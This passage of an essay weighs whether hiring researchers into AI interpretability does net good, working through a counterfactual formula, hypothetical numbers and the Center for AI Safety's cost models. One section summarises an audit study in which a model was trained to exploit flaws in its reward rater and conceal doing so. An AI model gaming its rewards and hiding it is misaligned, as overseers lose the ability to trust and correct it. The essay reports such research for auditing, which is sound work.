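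The proportion probably also varies between projects. Some critics would prefer that researchers study what models value, since this has fewer uses in capabilities research than a general theory of how networks store information. Others answer that general understanding helps people find problems they didn't know to look for. Researchers can also share a risky result with a few trusted groups and publish the rest. This reduces k, but it also reduces s if outsiders would have used the result to make models safer.

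### Evidence from audits and training

Some of the most direct evidence of safety value comes from audits, in which researchers try to find out what is wrong with a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from the automated system that rated its answers, even by exploiting that system's known flaws, and to hide that it was doing so. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what was wrong. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data worked it out, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

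The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, an interpretability tool that separates a network's internal activity into features that people can try to label. They also searched the training data and tried unusual prompts, so their success can't be attributed to interpretability alone. The model's makers had planted the goal deliberately, and a goal that arose by accident might be harder to find.

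Google DeepMind's interpretability team was more disappointed with the same tool. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), it tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in users' requests. Much simpler classifiers, trained directly on the model's internal activity, did better on unfamiliar requests, and the team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority. The result counts against sparse autoencoders more than against interpretability as a whole, since the simpler classifiers also rely on a model's internals.

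Interpretability can improve training as well. *Persona Vectors* (2025) identified patterns of activity in small open models that correspond to traits such as flattery and making things up. Researchers could measure these patterns to flag training data that was likely to make a model worse, and could add a pattern during training to limit how much of the trait the model picked up. Both a safety team and a company whose customers complain about invented facts would want to do this. Someone who expects the method to keep working in much stronger models can count most of its value towards s, but someone who expects it to fail in them would count most of it towards k, because it would mainly help companies sell today's models and pay for the next ones.

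## How the assumptions change the sign

Suppose the physicist's two friends stop arguing in general terms and put numbers into the formula. The numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured most of them. The friends agree on three. Half of the work in any safety post would exist without the person who holds it, so a and b are both 0.5. Recruits spend a tenth of their later careers on capabilities research, so e is 0.1, close to what the 8:1 ratio for MATS alumni implies. The net effect of a hire is then

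0.45(s − k) + (p_C − 0.1)(1 − c) − 0.5 p_S t

where 1 is the harm done by one extra capabilities career.

The first friend, who views interpretability favourably, thinks a career in any kind of safety research offsets five capabilities careers (s = t = 5), the low end of the range MATS gave in 2023. She sets the spillover k at only 0.2. The second friend, who is sceptical, sets s at 0.3 and k at 0.5, so by his estimate an interpretability career does slightly more harm than good even if nobody leaves it. He also assumes for now that none of the recruits would have done other safety research.

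| View | Recruit's alternative | c | Interpretability work | Capabilities research | Other safety work lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | p_C = 0.5, p_S = 0.2 | 0.5 | +2.16 | +0.20 | −0.50 | **+1.86** |
| Favourable | certainly other safety research | 0.5 | +2.16 | −0.05 | −2.50 | **−0.39** |
| Favourable | certainly physics | 0.5 | +2.16 | −0.05 | 0 | **+2.11** |
| Sceptical | p_C = 0.5, p_S = 0 | 0.5 | −0.09 | +0.20 | 0 | **+0.11** |
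| Sceptical | p_C = 0.5, p_S = 0 | 0.9 | −0.09 | +0.04 | 0 | **−0.05** |
| Sceptical | p_C = 0.1, p_S = 0 | 0.5 | −0.09 | 0 | 0 | **−0.09** |
| Sceptical | certainly physics | 0.5 | −0.09 | −0.05 | 0 | **−0.14** |

In the first row, the interpretability work is worth 0.45 × (5 − 0.2) = 2.16. The hire prevents (0.5 − 0.1) × 0.5 = 0.20 of a capabilities career, and other safety teams lose 0.5 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.50.

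### Where each friend's answer flips

The first friend's estimate depends little on how easily AI companies can replace people. If she raises c from 0 to 1 in the first row, the total only falls from 2.06 to 1.66. Her answer can turn negative if enough of the recruits would otherwise have joined another safety team. The +1.86 is an average over three kinds of recruit. Those who would have gone to capabilities teams are worth +2.61 each, those who would have left AI are worth +2.11, and those who would have joined another safety team are worth −0.39.

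That last group produces a loss because the other team gives up half of a full career, while interpretability gains half of a career that includes some spillover and some later years on capabilities. The move breaks even if the recruit would do about 17% more good in interpretability than in the other post. If the first friend doesn't know where a recruit would have gone, but thinks it was either another safety team or a job outside AI, she should expect a gain unless the chance that it was a safety team is above 84%.

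For the sceptical friend, the interpretability work is a small fixed loss of 0.09, so everything depends on whether the hire prevents enough capabilities research to cover it. With p_C at 0.5, it does so exactly when

0.4(1 − c) = 0.09, or c = 0.775

and with c at 0.5, it does so exactly when

0.5(p_C − 0.1) = 0.09, or p_C = 0.28

The two break-even points lie on one curve, p_C = 0.1 + 0.09/(1 − c). If c is 0.8, hiring is worthwhile only if more than 55% of recruits would otherwise have gone into capabilities research. If c is above 0.9, then on his view even a recruit who would otherwise certainly have trained larger models isn't worth hiring.

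Twenty-one percent of MATS scholars would otherwise have taken non-alignment jobs at technology companies, which is short of 0.28. Even if all those jobs had been in capabilities research, the hires would do good on the sceptical friend's numbers only if c were below about 0.18. However, p_C for a whole career could be higher.

So the friends should look for different evidence. She needs to know how many of the recruits other safety teams would otherwise have hired, and he needs to know how many would have gone to capabilities teams and how easily those teams fill their posts.

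His +0.11 is less secure than it looks, though, because it depends on setting p_S to zero. Someone can think interpretability is nearly useless and still think highly of other safety research. If he keeps s at 0.3 but sets t at 5, the total falls to zero when there is a 4.4% chance that the recruit would have done other safety research. At 10% it is −0.14. Such a sceptic has the same reason as the first friend to worry about losing other safety work, and much less room for error.

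### Assumptions that move together

The sceptical friend changed the estimate from +0.11 to −0.05 by raising c to 0.9 and leaving a at 0.5. He assumed that AI companies can easily replace a capabilities researcher but interpretability teams can't easily replace their own researchers. That may be true, but both hire from the same labour market, so whatever makes one post easy to fill will often make the other easy to fill too.

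If all three replacement shares equal the same number r, the formula becomes

(1 − r)[0.9(s − k) + (p_C − 0.1) − p_S t]

and r can no longer change the sign. With the sceptical friend's s, k and p_C, and p_S at zero, the bracket is +0.22, so the hire does some good however replaceable everyone is. If he raises a to 0.9 along with c, his total is +0.02 instead of −0.05. The hire does harm only if the part of a capabilities researcher's work that nobody else would do is less than 45% as large as the same part of an interpretability researcher's. "Everyone is replaceable" is therefore an argument that hiring matters little. To argue from replaceability that it does harm, he has to show that the posts differ.

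Interpretability projects with the most spillover may also be the most replaceable. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* (2026) argues that an AI company will pay for safety research until another dollar spent on it brings in no more money than a dollar spent on capabilities. If an outsider does safety work that the company finds commercially useful, the company would probably have paid for something like it anyway.

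To see what that does to the sum, suppose half of all interpretability projects are commercially useful, with k = 0.9 and a = 0.9, and the other half aren't, with k = 0.1 and a = 0.1. The averages are still 0.5 and 0.5, as the sceptical friend assumed. But the harmful projects would mostly have happened anyway, and the useful ones mostly wouldn't. The interpretability term is now

0.9 × ½ × [0.1 × (0.3 − 0.9) + 0.9 × (0.3 − 0.1)] = +0.05

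where using the averages gave −0.09. In the row with p_C at 0.1, that is enough to turn a loss into a gain.

The essay also identifies a harm that this calculation leaves out. If a talented researcher does the commercially useful work for less than the company would have paid someone else, the company can spend the savings on capabilities. The essay describes this effect as minor because companies' safety budgets are small. But it would make a perfectly replaceable safety researcher slightly harmful, whereas the formula gives her interpretability work a value of zero.

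### Two recruits out of a hundred

Assumptions can also go together in particular people. Suppose a programme recruits 100 people and the sceptical friend is right about s and k. Ninety-eight of the recruits are like those in his first row, worth +0.11 each. The other two are exceptional, and get 20 times as much done as the others in any job. They would most likely have stayed at universities, so p_C for them is 0.1. Once they know how to work with large models, capabilities teams pursue them, and they spend 60% of their later careers there (e = 0.6). Those teams could not easily have found anyone as good (c = 0.2). Each of the two contributes

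20 × [0.4 × 0.5 × (−0.2) + (0.1 − 0.6) × 0.8] = −8.8

The 98 typical recruits together contribute +10.8 and the two exceptional recruits contribute −17.6, so the programme does harm overall (−6.8), even though 98 of its 100 hires do good.

An evaluator could easily miss this if she averaged each input over the 100 recruits. She would correctly find that e was 0.11, p_C was 0.49, c was 0.49 and the average recruit did 1.38 times as much work as a typical one. With these values, the formula gives a total of about +14. She would not see from the averages that the same two people had the high output, the late exit and the low replacement share.

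Exceptional recruits can just as easily raise a programme's total. If these two had been likely to join capabilities teams otherwise (p_C = 0.9) and had then mostly stayed in interpretability (e = 0.1), they would be worth +11 each and account for two thirds of the programme's total benefit.

Under the favourable view, by contrast, the two who leave are still worth +11.2 each because the 40% of their careers they spend on interpretability is so valuable. The first friend would regret losing them but wouldn't think hiring them was a mistake.

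A factor of 20 may seem extreme. According to figures from Kyvik (1989), cited in *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, about a fifth of tenured academics at Norwegian universities produced half the output, which makes the average member of that group four times as productive as the average academic outside it. With a factor of 4, the total would turn negative only if at least six recruits in 100 were exceptional. However, publication counts may understate how much the best researchers matter. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* considers it reasonable for estimates of research ability to differ by several orders of magnitude between people who have a publication record, but advises much less confidence in estimates made before then.

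### The Center for AI Safety's models

The most detailed published attempt at this kind of estimate is the set of models that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) released in 2023. They account for counterfactual careers by defining a programme's benefit as the quality-adjusted research years its participants produce with the programme, minus those they would have produced without it. One quality-adjusted year is a year's work by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them). The models weight other people and topics up or down from this baseline; a professor counts as ten scientists, and an engineer or PhD student as a tenth of one.

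CAIS's simplest example is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would work for 58 years. The programme leads them to study adversarial robustness, which has a relevance of 1, instead of something of little use to safety, which has a relevance of 0. It therefore adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 research years per student, or 11.6 in total, which is 58 per million dollars.

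The models differ most from the formula for the physicist in their use of a relevance of 0. A student who would otherwise have studied butterflies and one who would otherwise have made large models cheaper to train could both get a 0, so the programme gets no extra credit for recruiting the second. No career in the published examples has a negative value. The models allow for some students moving to less relevant topics after their PhDs and for people leaving AI, but a graduate who joins a capabilities team only stops adding to the total, rather than reducing it.

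They also track only the participants' own work. The published equation has no term for the runner-up who would have taken the same research post, which amounts to setting every replacement share to zero.

Adding capabilities research to the simple example can change its sign. Suppose the students spend a tenth of their research years on capabilities, and one such year cancels one year of adversarial robustness work. The benefit falls from 11.6 to 9.3, which makes little difference. But if one year of capabilities research cancels ten years of safety research, as in the race described by Gooen and Shovelain, the result is

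11.6 × (0.9 − 0.1 × 10) = −1.2

If the students would otherwise have spent a fifth of those years on capabilities, the estimate for the same programme is +22. There is no way to distinguish these cases under CAIS's original assumptions.

The models can produce a negative result in one situation, when participants would otherwise have worked on something more relevant. The models could therefore represent the first friend's worry about other safety teams.

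For real programmes, CAIS estimated 340 research years per million dollars for undergraduate research stipends, 140 for a student group at a top university, 19 for its own discontinued summer course in machine-learning safety and 4.7 for the Atlas Fellowship, which taught rationality to high-school students.

The summer course did badly mainly because CAIS thought it barely changed the relevance of its students' later research. The counterfactual therefore matters a great deal even when no values are negative.

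CAIS describes these inputs as first-pass guesses, most of them made second-hand after brief thought. It also reports that switching between two plausible opinions about which topics are relevant could change a programme's result by a factor of 1,000. An estimate of the value of interpretability training from these models therefore largely reflects the user's own opinion of interpretability.

The physicist's formula treats all years alike, and would be improved by the discount in CAIS's models. CAIS counts research done a year from now as worth 20% less than research done today, because an early start in a young field can attract others to it. It suggests, for example, that if mechanistic interpretability had arisen a year earlier, the field might have 20% more researchers. Discounting makes late exits less important. If the physicist leaves after four of her twenty years, CAIS's discount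 cuts her e from 0.8 to 0.4. On the sceptical friend's numbers, with p_C and c both at 0.5, this changes her total from −0.17 to −0.01. But CAIS bases the discount on how young fields grow. Someone who expects capabilities researchers to do most harm in the last years before AGI would discount that harm less, and the physicist's exit would count for more.

### Later estimates

CAIS doesn't seem to have published a successor to these models in 2025 or 2026. Outsiders would struggle to apply the old ones to other programmes, because only one of the 17 programmes audited in *Do AI safety talent programmes work* publishes the full cost of each outcome it claims.

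Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* put the cost of producing one new safety researcher at up to about $30,000. Someone discussing the assessment assumed that each researcher would do ten quality-adjusted years of research, which gives 333 years per million dollars. This is almost the same as CAIS's figure for undergraduate stipends, but the ten years are a guess, and the calculation subtracts nothing for camp participants who go on to advance capabilities.

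Bergal's 2026 essay, *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, argues more simply that persuading an equally talented friend to spend a career on direct work nearly doubles your lifetime impact. Bergal notes that this depends on how good your own work would have been and how easily you can persuade people. But if the direct work does harm on balance, recruiting a friend nearly doubles the harm. Bergal acknowledges that field-building can do harm, but expects it to be very positive when thoughtful and well-informed people do it. She says she has no rigorous way to compare it with direct work.

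The closest thing to a newer model is the calculator in *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, which a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania published in 2026. It estimates that one early-career safety researcher does as much good as someone who gives about $5 million a year to GiveWell, which recommends cost-effective global health charities. It assumes that 30% of her work wouldn't have happened without her, so a is 0.7. The student calls the 30% a judgement call and doubts that anyone could measure it.

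The dollar figure isn't reliable. In May 2026 the student wrote in a correction that the calculator had used a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe and attributed it to a group of forecasters who had actually estimated 25%, and that other numbers were probably wrong too. More basically, the calculator multiplies positive numbers, so none of the available inputs can produce a result in which a safety career does harm.

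A commenter called this the biggest omission, and argued that much past safety research had done harm by making AI easier to sell. The student suggested fixing it by assuming that each doubling of the number of safety researchers has a 90% chance of reducing risk by 10% and a 10% chance of increasing it by 10%. The expected reduction is then 8% instead of 10%. When the possible benefit and harm are the same size, the sign changes only if harm is more likely than benefit.

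According to another commenter, a model by the research organisation Rethink Priorities already includes the possibility of harm. By default, it gives a small AI safety project a 3.6% chance of having any effect, and any effect a 30% chance of being bad. The project therefore has about a 2.5% chance of doing good and a 1.1% chance of doing harm.

Adding a chance of harm is an improvement, but a single probability for the whole field can't help anyone decide whom to hire. It would be the same for a physicist who would have stayed in physics as for an engineer who was about to join a capabilities team, even though on the sceptical friend's numbers one of those hires does harm and the other does good. The first commenter didn't think adjusting the inputs was the priority, and would instead advise people not to start a career in AI safety until they could explain why past safety research had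 done harm and how they would avoid doing more.
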